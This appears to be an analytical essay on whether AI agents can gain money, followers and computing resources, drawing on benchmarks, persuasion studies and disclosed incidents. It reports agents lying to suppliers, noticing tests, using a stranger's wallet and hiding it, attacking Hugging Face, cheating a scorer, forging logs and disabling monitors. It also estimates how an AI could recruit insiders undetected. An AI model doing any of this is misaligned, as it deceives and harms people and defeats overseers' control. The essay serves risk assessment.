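Some of the profits in the solo version also come from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier who discovered this might stop deliveries or sue. But dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

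Some models can also tell that they are being tested. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product had a set price sensitivity and basic demand. It suspected that its customers and suppliers were fake, placed only small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary. It came twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks that excessive caution explains only part of this result. A model with the same suspicion might take risks or tell lies that it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt, so test awareness could raise or lower scores.

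### Freelance work

A vending machine trial tests whether an agent can run one simple business for a long time. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests whether agents can do many kinds of work well enough for a client to accept it. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, such as product designs, animations and architectural drawings. Human judges compare the agents' work with the freelancers' work.

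The best agent at the launch was Manus, which did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth less than $2,000, little more than 1% of the roughly $144,000 for all 240, so Manus succeeded mostly at cheaper jobs. Much more capable models have come out since, so 2.5% is a starting point rather than a good estimate of what agents can do now.

The index measures the quality of the finished work. Unlike a freelancer, the agent doesn't have to find clients, persuade them to hire it, pass a platform's identity checks or pay tax. A client might refuse to hire an AI even if its work was good. If agents could do most of these projects cheaply, the price of the work would fall, so the $144,000 that people charged would overstate what a large number of agents could earn.

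But in one respect the score also understates what agents could earn, because an agent would choose jobs it was good at and could apply for thousands at once. A success rate of a few per cent might be enough to make money if the agent could tell in advance which projects it would get right. If it couldn't, it would have to pay for the computing on all its failures, and bad reviews would soon put clients off.

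### Simulated theft

An AI that steals money does not need to find customers. In December 2025, Anthropic published SCONE-bench, which tests whether AI models can find flaws in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to fixed rules. The researchers ran all the attacks in a simulation, so nobody lost money.

The benchmark contains 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The ten models Anthropic tested could together have taken about $550 million from 207 of them. But the models might have read about many of these thefts during training. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could together have taken $4.6 million from the contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended.

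Even the $4.6 million comes from contracts already known to have been robbed. An AI looking for money would first have to find such contracts among the many that are secure or empty, so Anthropic also tested 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The computing for the whole search cost $3,476, which left a surplus of $218, or about 6%.

A real thief would also have had to move the money and avoid being caught, which could easily have cost $218. Marino and Juels note that services that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money must often check their customers' identities, though not all do this well. Other attackers are looking for the same flaws, and the owners of the contracts can use the same models to find and fix them first.

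The result is still worrying because a small improvement would have made theft clearly profitable. At half the price, the same search would have made almost $2,000. Anthropic estimated that the amount its models could have stolen from recently exploited contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. That estimate relies on a small number of contracts that vary enormously in value, so projecting it far into the future would be unwise.

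### Profit per dollar

The table below compares profits before computing costs, assuming that Andon Labs paid for Luna's computing separately. An agent earns enough to pay for its own computing only if its figure in the last column is above $1.

| Money | Case | Profit before computing | Per $1 of capital | Per $1 of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | Andon Market, five months | about −$40,000 | −$0.40 | −$2.00 |
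| Real | Alpha Arena, all six models | about −$17,000 | −$0.28 | no figure |
| Real | Alpha Arena, Qwen3 Max alone | about $2,200 | $0.22 | no figure |
| Simulated | Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra | $15,015 | $30.03 | $18.54 |
| Simulated | Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol | $13,928 | $27.86 | $133.92 |
| Simulated | Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,735 | $17.47 | $18.35 |
| Simulated | SCONE-bench, GPT-5 on contracts with no known flaws | $3,694 | no capital needed | $1.06 |

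On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol made $134 for each dollar of computing, while Luna made about 35 cents at Andon Market, even before paying rent and wages. Part of the difference is that a real shop uses far more computing. Luna is on duty around the clock, answers the shop's telephone and monitors its cameras. Its AI bill was about $133 a day, roughly 60 times what GPT-6 Astra cost per simulated day. The simulated vending machine also has a steady supply of customers, but an SFGate reporter who visited Andon Market on a sunny weekday afternoon found nobody else there, according to Slashdot.

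The real-money results alone suggest that agents earn very little. Marc Andreessen's $50,000 gift to the bot Truth Terminal was more than twice what Andon Market took in over five months, and the shop also had to buy stock. Opening a shop today would be a poor way for an AI to raise money for a takeover.

But these results may soon be out of date. On Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.3 made $35 and Grok 4.7 made $10,537. Costs are also falling quickly. GPT-6 Sol reached 93% of GPT-6 Astra's balance for an eighth of the price, and Andon Labs published Sol's result within a month of Astra's release.

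Progress on Vending-Bench 2 has been more gradual than the Grok scores suggest. Andon Labs finds that the record has risen by about $822 a month, and a straight line fits the data well. At that rate, it would take almost five years to get from Gemini's score to the $63,000 that a strong human strategy might make. Newer models don't always earn more, since Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. A single vending machine can make only a limited amount of money, so models' ability to run larger businesses could be improving faster than their scores.

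It is harder to identify a trend in the real trials. Claudius went from losing money to mostly making it within a year, but its tools and instructions also improved. Luna then lost far more with a newer model because Andon Labs had given it a much harder job. A better test would keep the shop and the human help the same, change only the model, and charge the agent for its computing.

The evidence that agents earn little now is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of growth. But even small earnings can matter, because an agent that covers its computing costs can keep running after its sponsor loses interest. In Anthropic's simulated thefts, GPT-5 already made slightly more than its computing costs, before the costs of laundering the money. No agent has yet done anything comparable in the real shops.

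## Followers, persuasion and hired human help

An AI whose shop loses money could still get people to work for it if they liked it enough to volunteer, or if someone else paid their wages. Both have happened on a small scale. But attention is much easier to get than work, and most of the large numbers in news reports measure attention.

### Audiences

When Truth Terminal received Marc Andreessen's grant in 2024, it said it had 8,500 followers on X, in a conversation quoted by the Daily Dot. By October 2025 it had nearly 250,000, according to the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). Much of the growth presumably came from the GOAT boom, when the bot's posts could move the price of a token. The count was still high almost a year after GOAT's peak, but people rarely unfollow an account they have stopped reading.

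Neuro-sama, an AI character that plays games and chats with viewers on the streaming site Twitch, has a larger and more generous audience. Its channel had more than 700,000 followers by 2025, and in January of that year viewers bought tens of thousands of paid subscriptions in a single drive. The money went to Twitch and to the programmer known as Vedal, who runs the channel. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated character on Instagram, has over two million followers, but people write her posts. Her popularity shows that the public will follow someone who doesn't exist, but it isn't evidence that an AI could attract that many followers alone.

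Neuro-sama's subscribers pay for entertainment and some company. There seem to be no reports of any of these audiences taking a serious risk for the character they follow.

### Users who fought for GPT-4o

Some people became attached to GPT-4o, an AI with no public following in the usual sense. It was the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for more than a year, and many users liked its warm, flattering manner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Users protested under the slogan "Keep4o", and within days the company restored the model for paying customers.

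The second campaign failed, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people. Roughly 20,000 people signed a petition to save it, so probably only a few per cent of its daily users did something as easy as signing.

The first campaign is still the clearest case of human supporters getting a company to reverse a decision about an AI. They had leverage because they could cancel their subscriptions. But they were mostly asking for something they wanted themselves, and OpenAI controlled the model throughout. Their protests don't show that they would have obeyed GPT-4o if it had asked for something they didn't want.

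Threats would be stronger evidence of commitment, because making them can be a crime. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to users who sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. It is hard to tell whether these users were obeying the model or acting out of anger without knowing how many there were or whether the model had suggested the threats.

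### Spiral personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes characters that users' chatbots had taken on, which Lopez calls "spiral personas" because many were obsessed with spirals. These personas claimed to be conscious and persuaded their users to promote certain interests, such as "awakening" more personas like them. Users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", texts meant to let a persona be revived in a new conversation or on a different model.

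Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. This gives only a rough idea of the scale, because some accounts may not have been real cases and many users never post about their chatbots. If 2,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 were real cases, that would be one user in 400,000.

The pattern lasted for months. Lopez traces it from April 2025, and some of the users were recovering by August. There seems to be no count of how many users were still spreading personas a year later.

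Lopez says that psychosis was the exception and that many cases were fairly harmless, though she thinks most were parasitic. A commenter on her post objects that the users may have been misguided altruists who thought they were giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings. If so, they would be more useful to an AI seeking power than GOAT's investors were, because people who believe in a cause will often accept losses for it.

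So far the personas have mostly asked people to do easy things, like posting text. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict. One implication is that the most widespread personas will be those best at getting people to copy them. A persona could be very good at that without being able to persuade anyone to rent a server or quit a job.

### Testing AI against expert persuaders

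Fans and attached users are self-selected, so they reveal little about how well an AI can persuade an ordinary person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

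In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and rated it again. The software randomly chose whether the participant talked to an AI or to a human persuader, and the researchers didn't say which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics. Conversations with persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes.

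The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AIs still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points | Extra shift produced by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
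| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AIs seem to have won by saying more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Limiting the AIs to roughly the debaters' length and speed cut the checkable claims an AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Under that limit, the AIs did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against an AI and studying its methods. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

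An AI trying to win over soldiers or officials would have its full advantage in a long text conversation with someone willing to read. The advantage might be much smaller over the telephone, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second, though the experiments didn't test speech.

### What a donation of less than a pound shows

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to donate to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

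Compared with the control group, Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence per participant and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence, which made Claude more than three times as effective. It persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

The result is striking because canvassers ask strangers for money for a living. An AI can also hold thousands of these conversations at once. But Claude raised only 21.3 pence per conversation, so it would need more than 170,000 conversations to raise the $50,000 that Andreessen gave Truth Terminal. The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, or around £2 for ten minutes, which is over nine times what Claude raised in that time. Outside an experiment, many people would have ignored the message.

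The participants had only just received the £1, and giving it to a famous charity carried no risk. They didn't have to keep a secret, break a rule or explain themselves to their families. An AI that needed someone to work for it would have to overcome all of those obstacles, then make further requests after the person had time to think.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the effects lasted. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they gave participants another £1. The earlier conversations with Claude and with the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much people donated from it. In the political experiments, the AIs' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

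So one conversation with an AI doesn't usually turn someone into a lasting supporter. But an AI seeking helpers would presumably keep talking to them, and the researchers say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. GPT-4o's most attached users are better evidence of what repeated conversations do, because many had talked to it every day for months. They weren't a random sample, but an AI looking for helpers wouldn't need its helpers to be typical users.

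### People who signed up to work for AIs

An AI system that can pay people mostly doesn't need to persuade them. RentAHuman, a website Alexander Liteplo launched in early 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, place and price, and pay them for errands. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 people signed up by July.

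There is no comparable figure for completed and paid tasks, but early signs suggested there were few. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* found about 70 agents connected to the site when thousands of people had already registered. Thirty people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco, but the job was still unfinished after two days. Gadget Review could verify payment to only one worker, the chief executive of an AI start-up.

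RentAHuman reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, according to Liteplo's profile on its Y Combinator page. That is four cents per user per month. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so the figure doesn't measure what the workers earned.

The *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire to AI agents for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him, even when he asked for as little as $5 an hour. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. The delivery turned out to be a start-up's publicity stunt. For another job, he took a taxi to collect some flyers, but they weren't there.

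Many of the employers may also not really be AIs. JURIST says that an agent on the site usually works for the company or developer that connected it. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, says that the stories about bots hiring people were untrue. It relies on an investigation by Eva Wolfangel for the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which she interviewed people whom bots had supposedly hired.

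The sign-ups still suggest that hundreds of thousands of people would consider running an errand for an AI if it paid. An AI with money would probably have little trouble finding people for harmless jobs, and it might not have to hide that it was an AI.

### Errands, a party and a shop

Lobstar Wilde, the trading bot that gave away its tokens by mistake, asked strangers on X to write a poem, visit a landmark or throw a stone into a river, and paid them when they sent proof. It seems to have set these tasks itself. Reports disagree about the pay. ForkLog says that some users received tokens worth $500. SolanaFloor says the bot sent "roughly $500 worth of tokens to participants", which could mean $500 each or $500 in total. COIN360 says the reward was 500 tokens, which were worth less than $6 even after that weekend's rally. It is also unclear how many people took part. Even if the bot paid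 $500 each, this would show only that people will do quick, harmless errands for good money.

The agents in Sage's AI Village got some help for free. In 2025 Sage gave them the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. They wrote an interactive story, advertised a reading in a San Francisco park and recruited a human volunteer to run it, and 23 people came. The agents did much of the planning, but Sage had chosen the goal, and a free evening in a park with an unusual host is attractive in itself.

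Andon Labs' shop agent, Luna, has had the most sustained human help. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised jobs on the website Indeed, interviewed applicants by telephone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It had hired three people by August 2026. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), one of them says he had worked there part-time since the shop opened on 1 April. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Luna also found gig workers to prepare the shop, although The Next Web says Luna tried to hire a painter who was in Afghanistan.

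Luna has had less success at getting people to do what it wants. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissing him only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The worker who spoke to Pirate Wires described his boss as "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest he had ever had.

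Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages (Fortune, 2026). The company says it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. The staff therefore work under an AI's direction but depend on a human firm. The same is true of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona advertised for baristas and interviewed them by phone (Euronews, 2026).

| Case | People | Pay | Duration | Who set the task |
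| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RentAHuman | Over 776,000 registered, number paid unknown | $40 and $110 offered for two of the jobs described above | Mostly single errands | Usually people or firms acting through an agent |
| Lobstar Wilde | Unknown | From a few dollars to $500 in tokens, depending on the report | One short errand | Apparently the bot |
| AI Village event | 23 guests and a volunteer | None | One evening | The agents, towards a goal Sage chose |
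| Andon Market | Three staff before the dismissal | Wages guaranteed by Andon Labs | At least four and a half months for one worker | Luna, under Andon Labs' supervision |

These people were willing to do ordinary work for ordinary rewards. None of the cases tested whether they would do something dangerous or illegal, and running that experiment would be unethical.

### How many followers might keep helping

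An invented example shows how quickly a large audience can shrink. Suppose a bot has 200,000 followers, 1% of them act for it once and 1% of those keep acting:

$$200{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 20$$

Nobody has measured either percentage for a real bot, and the number of lasting helpers depends heavily on both. The bot would have 500 if both were 5%, but probably one or none if both were 0.2%. The percentages would also depend on the request, since more people will post a slogan than store a stolen computer in their garage. Some helpers would also lose interest, and if a fifth of the 20 gave up each month, one or two would be left after a year.

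Seizing power might take far fewer people than keeping today's AIs running. Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people do that work now, and twenty people could not replace them. Sitiveni Rabuka raided Fiji's parliament with about ten soldiers. One engineer with the right password could be more useful to an AI than a million followers. In the scenarios that Holden Karnofsky describes, an AI might start with a few people who rent it some property.

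The argument is a good reason not to take much comfort from the small numbers above. But Rabuka's ten soldiers had the backing of an army, and 20 random followers would be unlikely to include anyone in a similar position. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a job that would let them help an AI seize power, such as running a large data centre. A following of 200,000 would include about 20 such people. If they were no more likely than anyone else to become lasting helpers, the expected number of lasting helpers among them would be 20 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.002.

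An AI would therefore do better to find well-placed people and try to persuade them individually. At least one insider has taken a serious risk for an AI without any such campaign. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's LaMDA chatbot, came to believe it was sentient. He said that it asked for a lawyer and that he invited one to talk to it. He then went public, and Google dismissed him. LaMDA gained nothing from this, but Lemoine lost a good job over a system much weaker than today's. His case is well known because he spoke openly. An insider who helped an AI secretly would be far more useful to it, and the public would be less likely to find out.

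Recruiting insiders has its own danger, which is that one of them will report the attempt. Suppose that each person an AI approaches has a 5% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of telling someone. The AI would need to approach 20 people on average to find one helper, and the chance that none of the 20 would report it is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

To find five helpers, the AI would have to approach about 100 people, and its chance of staying hidden would be about 0.6%. Long private conversations could improve these odds. An AI that had talked to someone every day for a year might know whether that person was sympathetic before asking for anything. Millions of people already tell chatbots about their work and grievances.

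The AI could also avoid asking for loyalty. Some of Luna's applicants didn't know at first that an AI was interviewing them, and a contractor who receives instructions by email may never find out who wrote them. He can't report a plot he doesn't know about. But he will only do things that look like normal work, and he will probably call his manager if the instructions seem odd.

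## Money, computing power and access that AI agents took without permission

The people who sent tokens to Truth Terminal or took shifts in Luna's shop chose to do so. AI companies have also disclosed cases in which agents used money, computers or accounts that nobody had offered them. Most of these agents were being trained or tested. They took almost no money, but some gained a lot of access.

### Test tokens from a stranger's wallet

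On 26 June 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a crypto trading app and trying to run the app's code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Developers pay fees to run code there, using test tokens with little real-world value. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that nobody had given the model any tokens or permission to spend them. After failing to get some for free, it found a stranger's wallet whose password was already public. It paid the fees from that wallet, finished the task and left the payment out of its final report.

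When the model considered whether it had permission, it reasoned that anyone could steal the funds at any time and that the owner had effectively abandoned them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The loss was trivial, but the same reasoning would apply to real money in a poorly protected wallet. OpenAI considers this the main risk because the model relied on its own guess about harm instead of the owner's permission.

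### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case by far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to share a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, carried out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

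OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most about 6% of them used the board. But when the attack began, 533 agents were already active there, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A few agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. Holden Karnofsky assumes that AIs would cooperate against people, and these agents did cooperate even though they had different tasks. But nearly all the activity came from copies of a single unreleased model, so it is poor evidence of how AIs from rival companies would behave.

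Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one production machine, according to OpenAI's technical report. They obtained credentials for the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets and a database, and that Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had reached its users.

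The agents also took control of some of OpenAI's systems. From 26 June to 5 July they had administrator access to a service that supplied them with software. By 19 July, the day OpenAI noticed, they had full control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers). Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell said OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. The size of that chunk is hard to judge without knowing the size of the cluster. There also seems to be no public evidence that the agents used the cluster to run more copies of themselves.

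Despite this effort, the agents gained nothing that helped them pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly thought it would check how they had found the answer.

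Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. A week later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Many of the agents had already stopped running on 12 July, including every main coordinator of the attack that METR identified.

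### Other cases

From 24 May to 22 June, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they posted under more than 3,700 names and used the site to pass each other answers to web-search tasks. When a moderator began deleting the posts, backup pages appeared. The agents gained about a month of free storage and a way to communicate.

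Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which models had internet access by mistake during security tests. In the three it disclosed in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times and the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
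- An internal model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth case in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after trying and failing to abort. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

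An earlier case involved computing power. In December 2025, researchers working on ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had used some of their graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. The researchers first took the firewall's alerts for an ordinary security problem, according to their account, which is quoted in the forum thread *AI compromised sandbox to mine crypto without prompting on its own initiative*.

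There seems to be no public record of how much ROME mined or whose wallet received the coins. Unless the agent controlled that wallet, it gained no money. Mining can also cost the owner of the chips much more than it earns. Suppose someone mines on 1,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, and each chip earns 5 cents an hour. In a day, the owner loses $48,000 worth of computing and the miner makes $1,200.

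Companies have disclosed more incidents since October 2026, but these involved data or attempts to gain access, not wealth. OpenAI said that a model had downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website in June without permission. In November it disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an outsider, but had never run them. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents searched Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and records of a mathematics test. The company running them, Trajectory Labs, had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. It says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

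### Resources for a task and resources for later

An agent that takes something to finish a job has no reason to keep taking once the job is done, whereas an agent trying to gain power would keep resources it had no immediate use for, even after the job ended. In the wallet case, the model was clearly trying to finish a job, since it seems to have spent only what it needed for the fees. In Anthropic's cases, the models were likewise trying to complete security exercises.

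The attack on Hugging Face is the closest case to AI agents accumulating resources. OpenAI says that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and looked for access, credentials and information that might be useful to the "collective". Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation lists getting shared infrastructure or credentials among the agents' reasons for joining. One agent broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. It found nothing that helped with its task, but the agents kept the application as a base for later attacks.

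Those agents were stockpiling for use within days, mostly to cheat on the same test. No published case clearly shows an agent building up resources for a purpose of its own. ROME's mining might be an exception, because cryptocurrency is useful for almost anything, but the public evidence doesn't show what the agent would have done with it.

Reports on the attack describe some agents risking failure at their own tasks to gather information for the others, so these agents had partly replaced OpenAI's goal with the group's. This makes it harder to maintain the reassuring view that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, gave a month earlier, soon after the attack. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the models were still pursuing the goal OpenAI set but had found an unexpected way to do it.

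The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning and is better than one might expect. METR found that although many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, they showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. An AI that expected people to read its reasoning might be more careful about what it wrote.

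### Money compared with access

| Case | What the agents obtained | Money gained | How long they had it | Apparent purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test wallet | Tokens to pay fees | Practically none | One task | Getting an app to run |
| Hugging Face | Use of 41 servers, credentials, private code and data | None reported | About two and a half days | Learning how a test was scored |
| OpenAI's own systems | Control of a software service, then of a research cluster | None reported | About nine days for the service, a day or so for the cluster | Mostly passing the same test |
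| DSEwiki | Storage and a way to communicate | None | About a month | Sharing answers |
| Anthropic's four cases | User data, accounts, software running on 15 systems | None reported | No figure | Completing security exercises |
| ROME | Computing power | No figure | No figure | Unclear |

Money would not have helped these agents pass their tests, so the empty column is only weak evidence that they couldn't have taken any. In simulations, models had already stolen millions of dollars from programs that hold cryptocurrency. A criminal with the same access to Hugging Face might have sold the data or demanded a ransom.

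Access can also be more useful than money for seizing power, but Hugging Face's servers hold datasets, and controlling them gave the agents no authority over soldiers or officials. OpenAI's cluster was more relevant because an AI could run copies of itself there. But OpenAI could switch it off, and the agents lost it soon after the company noticed.

### What late discovery leaves out

During an audit of earlier runs, OpenAI found the wallet case on 25 September, 91 days after it happened. Forlini reports that the company had publicly listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of which had happened in May or June but took months to discover or disclose.

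Delays like this mean that the known total is always out of date. If incidents happen at a steady rate and take the same time to find, the number still hidden on any given day is the rate multiplied by the delay. With an invented rate of one a week and the delay from the wallet case, that would be

$$\frac{1\ \text{incident}}{7\ \text{days}} \times 91\ \text{days} = 13\ \text{incidents}$$

The true number of incidents would be higher, because some are never found. Delays before incidents come to light also make recent months look better than they were. The small number of incidents listed after June may partly reflect real improvement, since OpenAI has blocked models from using the live internet in training and tests and now monitors all of those runs. But OpenAI has also found several agents launching software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled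 their own safety monitors* (2026)).

People can notice an incident without understanding it. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. A month later, a security tool raised an alarm about the ExploitGym agents, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight.

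Someone whose money was stolen would notice, but might not know that the thief was an AI. If an agent stole $1 million in cryptocurrency and nobody traced it, the theft would probably be counted as human crime. North Korean hackers stole 2,000 times that amount in 2025.

### Company discretion and concealment

AI companies also decide which incidents to make public. Someone on OpenAI's San Francisco network was browsing DSEwiki by 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day. The public learned about the editing only on 4 September, from outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated such behaviour as a research question. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

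Even outside investigators depended on the company. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood examined, left the compromise of its own systems out of the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information from their report. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. Few incidents will get this much attention. The investigation took three people six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

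The agents also altered some of the evidence. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). The ones it saw were small tests meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But the investigators relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts because there were so many, and one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also used in the attack. They say they may have missed more sophisticated forgeries. An agent that was good at hiding what it kept would also be the least likely to appear in any report.

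### How publicity exaggerates the danger

Headlines can exaggerate what AI agents have taken. *Android Authority* covered the test tokens under the title *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*. Readers could easily think the AI had stolen a lot of money, but the model had paid a fee with tokens worth practically nothing. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* quotes one commentator who calls the rogue-AI narrative "definitely overblown", though he considers the speed of the attack a massive shift.

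Counts of incidents can be misleading too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, its highest rate so far. The count relies on conversations that users share publicly, and most of that period came after the news about Hugging Face. People who had just read about rogue agents were probably more likely to notice strange behaviour and post about it. The count also includes cases in which an AI deceived a user but obtained nothing.

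The tests also ran without ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when these were in place. Tests without those protections show what a model might do if they failed, but greatly overstate how often the public version would do it.

Publicity probably inflates the number of incidents more than the known gains, because the companies themselves report that agents gained no money. Late discovery and concealment could hide gains of any size. The documented total is therefore better evidence that agents rarely make large gains than that no agent has kept a small one.

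### Looking for accumulation from outside

Outsiders could try to detect AI agents secretly accumulating resources without waiting for companies to report it. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose using open-source intelligence, piecing together evidence from public sources. They interviewed 14 specialists and drew up a list of 12 signs that an AI might be operating outside human control.

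Several of these signs concern resources. An escaped AI would need computing power, and unless it had its own machines, it would have to keep contacting one of the few companies that rent out advanced models. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to these companies the most reliable place to look for one. Unusual bills and purchases of computing power could also be clues. Outsiders would struggle to spot an AI copying itself between machines, but the paper rates detection as highly feasible for regulators with access to company records.

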